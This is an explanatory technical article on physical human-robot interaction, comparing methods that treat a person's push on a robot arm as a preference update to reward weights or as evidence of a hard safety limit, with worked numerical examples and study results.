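# Telling constraint corrections apart from preference corrections in physical human-robot interaction

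## What a push on a robot can mean

Physical human-robot interaction is the study of physical contact between people and robots, such as when a machine helps a patient stand, a person and a humanoid carry a table together, or someone shoves a robot arm out of the way. The shove is a physical correction, which is a push, pull or twist by which a person changes a robot's motion during a task. The robot can sense the push but not the person's reason for it, so its designers have to decide what, if anything, it should do differently afterwards.

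A robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee from a shelf to a table, along a path that crosses over an open laptop. A person at the table pushes the arm aside, so the mug goes round the laptop and nothing spills. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a study in which ten people pushed an arm off a path over a laptop to teach it to go round. The experimenters had decided the right behaviour beforehand, so the meaning of the pushes was clear. In a kitchen, where nobody has decided this, the same push has at least three plausible meanings.

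The person may believe that liquid must never pass over electronics. The push is then a constraint correction, which marks a hard limit that the robot should respect regardless of the effect on the task. From then on, the arm should go around the laptop, and around the phone next to it, even if the detour takes three times as long. If clutter blocks every detour, the robot should leave the mug on the shelf.

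The person may instead want a bit more room between the mug and the laptop. The push is then a preference correction, which expresses a soft preference that the robot may trade off against other aims. Next time, the arm should swing wider if there is space, but on a crowded table it may pass as close as it did this time.

The push may instead have kept hot coffee away from the hand of someone reaching for the laptop at that moment. This is a momentary correction, prompted by a passing event, and it should change only the current motion. Tomorrow, if nobody is reaching for the laptop, the arm should follow its original path straight over the keyboard.

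### Weights and limits

A planned path is a list of positions that the arm means to pass through, one for each moment of the task. To choose among paths, a robot needs some way of comparing them, and the usual way starts from features. A feature is a measurable property of a motion, such as its length, the tilt of the mug or the distance from the laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, score a path $\xi$ by adding up its features, each multiplied by a number:

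$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_N\Phi_N(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path $\xi$, and $\theta_i$ is its reward weight, which determines how much the feature counts. The robot follows the path with the highest total reward.

A hard limit constrains the robot's optimisation instead of adding a term to its reward. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the robot minimises a cost subject to $g(\xi) \le 0$, where $g$ is positive for any path the person would call unsafe. This $g$ is a weighted sum of features, so a limit and a preference can use the same features. The sum ranks paths when it serves as a reward, but as a limit it excludes some paths before the ranking starts.

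An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the robot takes the path with the lowest penalty, where each centimetre of path adds one point and each centimetre that the mug travels above the laptop adds $w$ more. The direct path is 60 cm long, with 30 cm above the laptop, so its penalty is $60 + 30w$. The way round is 90 cm long, so its penalty is 90. With $w = 2$, the direct path's penalty is 120 and the robot goes round, just as it would if it had learned a rule about liquids. But if someone then leaves a stack of boxes on the table and the way round grows to 150 cm, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. With $w = 10$, it would still do so if the way round were longer than 360 cm, and any finite weight has such a threshold. If instead the robot must keep $g(\xi)$, the number of centimetres above the laptop, at or below zero, it can't take the direct path however long the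 way round becomes. The drawback is that such a constraint can rule out every path, and then the robot has to stop.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues in general against using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. It is about training neural networks, but the argument also applies to planning. A weight sets how violations trade off against other objectives, but it doesn't set how large the violations can be, so lowering the weight relaxes the requirement even though it looks like routine tuning. Sometimes no weight works. In the paper's example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x = \arcsin\epsilon$, on the edge of the permitted region. If a penalty $c\sin x$ replaces the limit, the best $x$ is $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which breaks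 the limit, and 0 for every $c$ above 1, which is more cautious than the limit requires.

Penalties that apply only to violations do better. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, however, smooth ones generally match a true limit only as their weight goes to infinity, and finite weights are enough only for certain non-smooth ones. Xie and colleagues do use a penalty in their computations, but it grows without bound as the path nears the edge of the permitted region, so no improvement elsewhere can outweigh it.

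Weights can still be the right tool for preferences, and Ramirez and colleagues say that penalties may suit soft preferences better. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition from planning research, in which a preference is a condition that the user would like to see met but will accept seeing unmet if meeting it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. A person with a preference about the laptop wants the robot to set that preference aside when the boxes appear.

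### From torque to corrected path

The robot senses the push in its joints. Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Interaction*, describe the usual sensor, in which an elastic part between the gearbox and the next link twists slightly under load and strain gauges turn the twist into an electrical signal. That signal combines the torque from the person's push with the torque the arm needs to hold itself up and move. *LETS* (2026), a paper on remote-controlled arms, writes the measured torque as a sum, $\tau_m = \tau_{\text{free}} + \tau_{\text{ext}}$. The robot predicts $\tau_{\text{free}}$ from a model of its own body, subtracts it from the measured torque, and treats the remainder as contact.

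So the "push" is an estimate. Many arms have no torque sensors and use motor current instead. *FACTR 2* (2026) points out that on these arms the remainder also includes sticking friction, slack in the gears and the effects of temperature. Still, the method needs no touch-sensitive skin, and *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) shows that it can detect contact anywhere along the arm. It produces one number per joint, many times a second. These numbers depend on where the hand pushes as well as how hard, and they contain no information about nearby objects such as a laptop.

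Most robots that work near people respond to these forces through impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper, anchored to the planned path. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues use, the motors apply

$$u = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot q_r - \dot q)$$

where $q$ is the actual joint position, $q_r$ the planned one, dots mark velocities, $K$ is the stiffness and $B$ the damping. A steady push moves the joint until the spring term balances it. At a stiffness of 35 newton-metres per radian, a value from one of the experiments below, a push of 3.5 newton-metres shifts the joint by a tenth of a radian, or about six degrees. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back.

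A robot with only impedance control never changes its plan, so it behaves as if every push were momentary. Even when a push is momentary, the arm can return too early, because it starts back when the pushing stops, and the hand that was reaching for the laptop may still be there.

To get anything lasting out of a push, the robot needs more than one displaced point. Trajectory deformation is a rule that spreads a brief push over the rest of the planned path to give a whole corrected path. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive one by asking for a bend that goes with the person's force and is as free of jerk as possible, since human reaching movements are smooth in that way. They hold position and velocity fixed at both ends of a time window, so that the bent stretch leaves the old path and rejoins it without a jolt. Losey and colleagues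 later wrote such a rule compactly as

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1}U_h$$

with $\xi_r$ the planned path, $\xi_h$ the corrected one, $U_h$ the push, $\mu$ a number that sets how far the path gives way, and $A$ a matrix that ties each point to its neighbours. Without that tie, only the touched point would move and the path would have a spike in it.

Losey and O'Malley tested their version with ten people, who held a robotic wrist device as it traced a circle with two obstacles in the way. Adding deformation to impedance control reduced average applied torque from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres, and the share of time people spent pushing from 58% to 21%. Collisions and tracking error rose slightly. Neither increase was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could miss a real one.

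Much of the corrected path comes from the designer. The person touched the arm at one place for perhaps half a second, and the designer chose the window (1.25 seconds in that experiment), the smoothness and the size of the bend. The 2017 rule even assumes that the person would have kept pushing equally hard throughout the window, whereas the later rule counts the force only at the moment of contact. If the robot then computes which features the corrected path improved, the result partly reflects its own interpolation.

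Hogan proposed impedance control in 1985, and for decades engineers mostly treated a push as a disturbance that the robot should yield to safely before returning to its path. From 2017 onwards, Losey, Bajcsy and their co-authors argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so an intentional push carries information about the task. Their robots update reward weights from the path as deformed by the push. In 2024, Xie and colleagues presented what they believed was the first method for learning safety limits from this kind of human feedback.

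### How binding, and for how long

It is tempting to line up the three readings of the push from strictest to slightest: limit, preference, passing event. That runs two questions together. One is how binding the wish is, and "limit" and "preference" are answers to it. The other is how long the wish holds, and that is all "momentary" tells us. The answers combine freely:

| | Lasting | Temporary |
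|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | Never carry liquid over electronics | No hot coffee over the laptop while a hand is there |
| **Preference** | Keep somewhat further from the laptop | Swing wider this week, while papers cover the desk |

The top right cell, for strict but brief wishes, is the one that gets overlooked. No saving in path length would justify holding hot coffee over someone's hand, but the reason to avoid that spot is gone in seconds. A robot designed to treat brief wishes as weak would weigh the risk to the hand against the longer path, while one designed to treat strict wishes as permanent would avoid that corner of the table for years.

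In the notation above, a temporary limit is $g(\xi) \le 0$ together with a condition that says when it applies, and a permanent limit is the special case in which the condition always holds. The robot therefore has to learn the condition as well as the limit, and there is some evidence that robots can easily fail to record conditions. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which a resident fell ill for ten days and recovered, while a robot kept written notes on where things were. A week after the recovery, the robot's note-keeping programs held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. Most of these notes included a time of day or the word "always", and none included the illness. A note that a glass is "always" on the nightstand is the same sort of mistake as a permanent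 ban learned from one outstretched hand, but the study bears on corrections only by analogy, because it involved no pushes and concerned where objects were.

Most published methods assume an answer to at least one of the two questions before anyone touches the robot. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) observe that people correct robots over task progress, safety constraints or personal preferences, but that earlier work has mostly treated these corrections as demonstrations or preferences. Losey and colleagues write that someone might push a robot arm carrying coffee because the mug is about to spill or because it is travelling higher above the table than the person likes. Their model represents both concerns as weights in the same sum. They also note that what people want can change from day to day, while their model holds the weights constant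 during the task.

Newer work mostly takes the same approach. *QuickLAP* (2025) adds spoken explanations to pushes but still learns a weighted sum. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns 876 corrections by 120 people into pairs of better and worse behaviour. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, lists "keep away from stove" alongside "move straight" as a motion preference. Narcomey and colleagues do distinguish required from desired behaviour, but they assume that the requirements are known and the preferences don't change.

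Xie and colleagues observe that people's corrections tend to steer a robot towards safer regions, so they instead treat each correction as evidence about a limit. If their arm goes round the laptop after a push, it has inferred where the limit lies but assumed that there is one. An arm built by Losey and colleagues might take the same route, but it would have inferred how much the laptop matters, on the assumption that avoiding it can be traded off against other goals.

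## The push as a sign of preference

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan, 2017), the paper behind the Robohub article, treats a push as a sign of preference because "human interventions are often intentional and occur because the robot is doing something wrong". The robot follows the path that scores best under its current weights, and a person who was happy with that path would have no reason to change it. So a push is evidence that the weights are wrong, and its direction suggests how to change them.

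Learning better weights from a push can also improve parts of the path that the person didn't correct. Suppose the arm is about to pass two obstacles and a person pushes it away from the first. A robot that only bends its path will clear the first obstacle but pass as close to the second as it had planned. A robot that has learned to give more weight to distance from obstacles will replan the whole path and stay farther from both. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, with a cup of coffee and a laptop. The robot that learned kept clear of the laptop after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

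### From a push to new weights

To turn this idea into a rule, Losey and colleagues first model the person. They suppose that the person has some weights $\theta$ in mind and wants the robot to maximise

$$r = \theta\cdot\phi(x) - \lambda\lVert u_h\rVert^2$$

at each moment. Here $\phi(x)$ lists the values of the features in the current state $x$, $u_h$ is the torque from the person's push, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the price of effort. The person knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't.

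The robot then needs to know how likely each push would be for each possible $\theta$. For this the authors use a noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(u_h\mid x,u_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r+u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r+\tilde u_h;\,\theta)}\,d\tilde u_h}$$

$Q$ is the total reward that follows if the robot's torque $u_r$ and the person's torque $u_h$ act together now and the robot behaves ideally afterwards. The model makes a push about 2.7 times as likely as one whose $Q$ is one unit lower. The older view, that pushes are random disturbances, is a special case in which every push has the same probability whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot learns nothing from them.

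Computing $Q$ for every candidate $\theta$ takes too long for an arm that must respond while a hand is on it. The authors therefore use trajectory deformation to turn the push into a corrected path $\xi_h$, and ask how likely that path is, given the planned path $\xi_r$:

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}}{\int e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\tilde\xi)-\lambda\lVert\tilde\xi-\xi_r\rVert^2}\,d\tilde\xi}$$

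The model now measures effort by the distance between the two paths, since a bigger bend takes a harder push. Penalizing this distance allows for half-finished corrections. Someone who would like the mug half a metre from the laptop may push it twenty centimetres and stop, because pushing further isn't worth the effort. Without the penalty, the model would treat twenty centimetres as close to the person's ideal.

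The integral in the denominator runs over every possible path. Losey and colleagues approximate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic around the planned path, so that the integral becomes a Gaussian one with a known answer. They are left with

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)\approx e^{\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r))-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}$$

This approximation is most accurate for weights close to the ones the robot planned with, because the planned path is the best path for those weights.

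The last ingredient is a prior, which says how plausible each $\theta$ was before anyone pushed. The authors use a bell curve centred on the robot's initial weights $\hat\theta^0$, with variance $\alpha$. If the pushes are independent of each other once $\theta$ is fixed, the most probable weights are those that maximise

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_h^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_r^\tau)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta^0\rVert^2$$

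The effort penalty has dropped out, because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^{t}+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

Each feature's weight rises or falls in proportion to how much higher or lower the feature is on the corrected path than on the planned one. The robot replans with the new weights, follows the new path under impedance control, and repeats the process at the next time step if the person is still pushing. Engineers would usually call $\alpha$ a learning rate and tune it by hand, but in this derivation it also reflects an assumption about how wrong the initial weights might be.

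Researchers already had nearly the same rule for learning from corrected waypoints and from complete demonstrations, as both papers acknowledge. The papers' contribution was to derive it for forces that a person applies while the robot is still moving.

### One update in numbers

Take the straight path over the laptop again, 0.60 m long with 0.30 m above the laptop, and let these two lengths be the features. The robot starts with weights of $-1$ for path length and $0$ for the laptop, so it only wants to be quick. A person pushes the arm sideways, and the deformation rule gives a corrected path 0.72 m long with 0.10 m above the laptop. The feature difference is $(+0.12, -0.20)$. With $\alpha = 5$, the new weights are

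$$(-1,\,0)+5\times(+0.12,\,-0.20)=(-0.4,\,-1.0)$$

The robot compares its options again, including a path all the way round that nobody has shown it. All the numbers are invented, and the best score in each column is in bold.

| Path | Length (m) | Above laptop (m) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.60 | 0.30 | **−0.60** | −0.54 |
| As pushed | 0.72 | 0.10 | −0.72 | −0.39 |
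| All the way round | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | **−0.36** |

After one push, the robot clears the laptop completely, but the weight on length has also gone from $-1$ to $-0.4$. The person didn't want longer trips. Going around the laptop requires a longer path, and the update treats every difference between the two paths as something the person preferred. The next time the robot trades path length against another feature, it will give length less than half its former importance.

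### Learning with real hands on the arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Each person tried each task twice with the update running and twice with impedance control alone. The experimenters demonstrated the behaviour they had chosen and asked people to get the arm to do it with as little pushing as possible.

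Learning reduced the total force people applied ($F(1,116) = 86.29$), the time they spent pushing ($F = 75.52$) and how far the robot deviated from the right behaviour ($F = 21.85$), all with $p < 0.0001$. On seven-point scales, people rated the learning robot higher than the one that didn't learn for understanding what they wanted (5.1 against 1.7) and for collaboration (4.8 against 1.8), but not for predictability (4.7 against 4.9). One person said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

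These effects are large, but the learning problem was easy. In each task the robot could change only one weight, the one that was wrong. A clumsy push in the laptop task could make it change its laptop weight too much or too little, but couldn't affect its weight for the cup's angle. The experimenters had also set the objective, so the study can't show how often pushes in a kitchen express a lasting objective.

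The side effect in the worked example becomes a practical problem when the robot has several adjustable weights. Losey and colleagues call it unintended learning. People find it hard to change only one thing about how a many-jointed arm moves, so someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also tilt it. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that each push is about a single feature. In the full version of their method, the robot works out how its path would change if it adjusted each weight alone, and picks the weight whose effect best matches the push. In the version they used, it picks the feature that changed most and leaves the other weights as they were. In the example above that feature is the laptop, so the new weights would be $(-1, -1)$. The robot would then follow the path as pushed, which scores $-0.82$, while the other two paths score $-0.90$. It would still favour short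 trips, but it would also still clip the corner of the laptop and need another push.

In a simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot that updated every weight interpreted the pull as a preference for keeping the cup close, so the person later had to push it away again. On average, the person corrected this robot during 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed with perfect accuracy, the two update rules produced the same behaviour.

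Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm, knowing which one they were using. The robot's features were path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the weight on height started out wrong, and in the other the weights on height and angle both did. When the robot updated every weight at once, people more often moved a weight away from its right value, for both angle ($F(1,81) = 44.91$, $p < 0.0001$) and height ($F = 22.02$, $p < 0.0001$). They also reported more undoing ($F(1,33) = 10.35$, $p < 0.01$), on questions such as whether they had to re-teach the robot something it had right at the start.

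The one-at-a-time rule ended closer to the correct weights when two were wrong. When only the height weight was wrong, it protected the cup's angle but left the height further from its target than the other rule did ($p < 0.001$). Total force and pushing time didn't differ significantly between the two rules, so the extra undoing didn't measurably increase the work.

### Reading pushes together, and doing without a feature list

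Updating one weight at a time still interprets each push on its own. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where that fails. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right end squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

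Li and colleagues instead score a whole series of $K$ pushes under each candidate $\theta$:

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta^{K-k}R(\xi_h^k;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert u_h^k\rVert^2$$

The first sum adds up the path's reward after each push, with older pushes counting for less if $\beta$ is below 1. The second penalizes effort. The robot then compares $D$ with the best score that any $K$ pushes could have reached under the same $\theta$. This comparison keeps the robot from misreading the first push. If no series of pushes could have moved the bag without squeezing it a little, a small squeeze is no evidence that the person is careless about groceries.

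Nine people each gave five series of corrections to the real arms, and the robot had to pick the intended weights from three candidates, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The robot was right 82% of the time when it interpreted each series as a whole, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each correction separately. In a simpler browser task with a single simulated robot, using the final path worked about as well as using the series, so the advantage depends on people being unable to fix everything at once.

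All these methods rely on a list of features that a designer wrote in advance. If the laptop isn't on the list, a push away from the laptop still changes something that is, and the robot adjusts that instead. Bobu and colleagues' remedy, which Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald summarise, is to learn less from a push when situational confidence is low, meaning that nothing the robot can consider explains the push well. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, drop the list. They train neural networks that map the robot's state directly to a reward, using demonstrations, corrections and people's rankings of paths they have watched. (The rankings are the "preferences" of the title.)

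All three kinds of input become comparisons. For a correction, the training makes the corrected stretch of path $\xi_c$ likely to beat an alternative $\xi'$, where

$$P(\xi_c \text{ beats } \xi')=\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\xi')}}$$

One alternative is the stretch the robot had planned. The others are small random distortions of the correction. These distortions give the network more to learn from, but using them requires the stronger assumption that the person's correction is better than anything close to it.

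Fifteen people, five for each of three tasks, taught a real robot arm with this method and three others. Mehta and Losey measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot's final path earned than the best path would have. Their method had significantly lower regret than two of the other methods on all three tasks, and significantly lower regret than the third on one task. None of the four methods used predefined features.

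Another experiment, with simulated people and a real robot arm, compared the networks with feature-based methods. When the robot knew every relevant feature, the networks did as well or worse. When it lacked one or more, the networks mostly did better, though one comparison was inconclusive. A feature list therefore helps only if the designer anticipated what people would care about.

More recent work by Wang and Fitzgerald assumes even less. It treats each of the 876 corrections they turned into pairs only as better than what it replaced, so a correction can be an acceptable rescue without being what the person would ideally want. They then tried to infer where the person wanted the arm to put an object, and measured the error in the robot's estimate, where zero is a perfect match. When the corrected and planned paths were compared point by point, the error was 1.57 with a weighted sum of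 features, the approach the field has mostly used, and 0.07 with a small neural network. This result concerns the goal of a movement rather than its style, and they haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the cause of unintended learning. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person may have intended any of these changes. The method therefore keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person move the objects until the motion is acceptable. If someone slides the laptop out of the way, only the laptop's position changes.

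In one of their tests, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot was supposed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models learned to single out the laptop from examples in which the arm moved. One model did so from examples in which the laptop moved, with the help of hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the gripper. The researchers made all the examples themselves and plan to study how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. Spoken explanations, as in QuickLAP, are another way to narrow down what a push was meant to correct.

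### "Never", "for now" and bad advice

The update always produces a finite weight, so the robot will still break a rule if obeying it requires a long enough detour. The way people teach makes this more likely, because weights change only while someone is pushing, and people stop pushing once the arm goes where they want. The weight therefore tends to settle not far above the lowest value that works for the current table layout, whether the person had a mild wish or an absolute rule. Using a neural network doesn't remove the problem. Mehta and Losey keep the reward for each state between $-1$ and $1$, so a forbidden state's reward can be at most 2 points lower than a perfect state's, and small improvements elsewhere along the path can add up to more than that.

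One reply is that many corrections are matters of degree. In Bajcsy and colleagues' opening example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. A robot that treated every such push as a ban would soon have no permitted paths left. A designer can also add known limits as separate constraints and use the weights for the rest, but this doesn't help when a push is the first sign of a rule.

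The update also assumes that the person's wish lasts. The final weights depend on the sum of all the feature differences, so a push in the first second counts as much as one in the last, even if the person was protecting a hand that has since moved away. In fairness, Bajcsy and colleagues set out to improve the rest of the current task, and they explicitly left open when learned weights should carry over to new tasks. People can also push the robot back, but somebody has to notice the needless detour first, and the experiments on unintended learning suggest that correcting what the robot learned is a nuisance even when the person who taught it is standing next to the arm.

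The remaining objection is to the premise that a push improves on the plan. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to correct it by hand. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the people and in 25% for the other half. More precise corrections took more physical effort, which supports the idea that people weigh precision against effort. But contrary to what the researchers had expected, people with the poor robot tended to withhold corrections it needed ($p < 0.0001$), and people with the good robot were more prone to give corrections it didn't need ($p = 0.017$).

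Withholding a correction only delays learning, because the rule doesn't update the weights unless someone pushes. An unneeded correction is worse because it changes weights that were already right.

The least favorable figures come from Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making no progress. The researchers trained a near-perfect reference controller for each task and used it to grade people's actions. On average, an action during a takeover left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in complete human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the takeover segments, the robot ended farther from the goal than it started. The person's action was better than the robot's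 in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

Participants in that study steered with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, while watching two camera views. They never touched a robot, which may explain some of their clumsiness, since a person holding a real arm can feel which way it is pushing. The grading also counts only progress towards the goal, so someone who deliberately steered wide out of caution would get a poor mark. The figures are a reason to be wary of treating corrections as expert advice, but they don't measure how often a push on a real arm misrepresents what the person prefers.

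Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by using corrections as soft guidance. Their robot learns by trial and error from a reward for completing the task, and actions taken during a takeover earn a small bonus, so the robot tries similar actions more often. It keeps two estimates of how good each action is. It chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus, and uses the one without the bonus to evaluate what comes next. With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of earlier actions, including the mistakes that led to the takeover. The bonus shrinks as takeovers become rarer.

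A real two-armed robot using this method successfully poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for a method that combined trial and error with imitating the corrections. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), human corrections similarly determine which combinations of joint movements the robot explores, and the task reward determines the final adjustment.

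Both methods depend on a reward that is independent of the person's corrections. For a robot pouring beans, that reward is whether the beans end up in the beaker. A robot has no such reward when it is learning how much room someone wants between a mug and a laptop, so if the pushes are misleading, it has no other data to correct them with.

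## The push as the mark of a limit

A passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car is probably trying to keep it within a safety limit, not asking it to give slightly more weight to comfort. Xie and colleagues start from three intuitions about corrections like this one. Corrections make a machine's motion safer on average. People usually give them early, while the motion is still acceptable, because a correction after a crash can't prevent it. And as danger gets closer, people care more about avoiding it and less about finishing the task, such as reaching a destination.

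If people behave this way, a weight describes them badly. A weight on the distance between mug and laptop counts each centimetre the same, whether the mug is half a metre away or right beside the keyboard. A limit hardly matters at half a metre but overrides everything else at the edge. Limits are also easier to teach, because a person only has to push in the right direction to show which side of a line is safe, whereas teaching a weight requires pushing about the right amount.

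### A planner with a limit to learn

Xie and colleagues call their method Safe MPC Alignment. MPC is model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again from wherever it has ended up. The designer supplies a task cost $J$, such as the distance to the target plus the effort of moving. The robot has to learn the weights $\theta$ in a limit of the form

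$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

The first feature has no adjustable weight, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the permitted region unchanged.

When it plans, the robot replaces the limit with its unbounded penalty, a logarithmic barrier, and minimises

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

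The safety margin, $-g_\theta(\xi)$, falls to zero at the edge of the permitted region, and $\gamma$ sets how far from the edge the robot prefers to stay. Under mild conditions, the path that minimises $B$ stays within the limit, and as $\gamma$ shrinks it approaches the best path the limit allows.

Xie and colleagues use the same formula as a model of the person. They assume that a correction, on average, points in a direction that lowers $B$, where $B$ contains the limit $\theta_H$ that the person has in mind. If $a$ is the average correction and $\nabla$ marks the direction of steepest increase, this means

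$$\langle a,-\nabla J(\xi)\rangle+\frac{\gamma}{-g_{\theta_H}(\xi)}\langle a,-\nabla g_{\theta_H}(\xi)\rangle\ge 0$$

The first term measures how much the correction helps the task, and the second measures how much it widens the safety margin. The fraction in front of the second term comes from differentiating the logarithm. With $\gamma=0.1$, the fraction is 0.1 when the margin is 1 and 10 when the margin is 0.01. The model therefore predicts that people will correct the robot mostly to help the task when it is far from the limit, but will give up a lot of progress for a slightly wider margin when it is close.

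Doubling the correction doubles both terms and leaves the inequality unchanged, so the robot learns the same thing from a light push as from a hard push in the same direction. Under Bajcsy and colleagues' update, by contrast, a push that bends the path twice as far changes the weights about twice as much.

### Two cuts from one push

The robot starts with a box of possible weights, its hypothesis space, and uses each correction to discard some of them. In an invented example with a single unknown, a mug passes $d$ metres to the side of a laptop. The task cost is $d^2$, because swinging wider takes longer, and the unknown $\theta$ is the smallest distance the person will permit, so $g=\theta-d$. The robot knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.40, and it tries the middle value, 0.20. With $\gamma=0.025$, its best path passes the laptop at 0.25 m.

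A person pushes the mug outwards. If the true limit were 0.10 m, the mug would already have more room than the person's own $B$ requires, and moving it further out would make $B$ worse. The same is true of any limit below 0.20 m, so the robot discards all of those. It also assumes that the person stepped in while the motion was still acceptable. A distance of 0.25 m must therefore be permitted, so the robot discards every limit from 0.25 m upwards. Together, these two steps narrow the range of possible limits from 40 centimetres to 5.

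With several weights, the same two deductions become

$$\theta\cdot h\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)<-\phi_0(\xi)$$

where the robot computes $h$ and $b$ from the correction and its current plan. The first inequality says that the correction lowered $B$. It starts out with $g_\theta$ in a denominator, but the margin is positive, so multiplying through by it leaves something linear in $\theta$. The second says that the plan was still safe. Each describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the robot keeps only the weights that lie in both.

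The boundary of the first half-space always passes through the robot's current guess, because the robot's plan minimises $B$ for that guess and a small change in any direction does not change $B$ to first order. A correction might therefore remove very little of the hypothesis space if the guess is near the edge, but it removes a good share if the guess is central, whichever way the person pushes.

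Xie and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the remaining space and use its centre, which a computer can find quickly. The more natural choice, the centre of mass, is very hard to compute when there are many weights. With the ellipsoid's centre, a known theorem guarantees that each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the volume when there are $r$ weights. The ellipsoid matters mainly for this proof, since guesses drawn at random from the remaining space needed almost the same number of corrections on average in a simulated pendulum task (11.88 against 11.76), though the number varied more and the computation took longer.

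### How many corrections are enough

Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius $\rho$. If the assumptions hold, no correction ever cuts into that ball. But every correction shrinks the space around it, and the space can't become smaller than the ball it contains. So the robot must find acceptable weights within

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

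corrections, where $\Theta_0$ is the starting box and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

Suppose there are two weights, a box of area 4, and a ball of radius 0.1. The ball's area is $\pi\times 0.01$, or about 0.0314, and each correction at least halves the space. The formula gives $\ln(0.0314/4)/\ln(0.5)\approx 6.99$, so seven corrections are enough. Seven halvings reduce the area from 4 to 0.03125, which is just too small to hold the ball.

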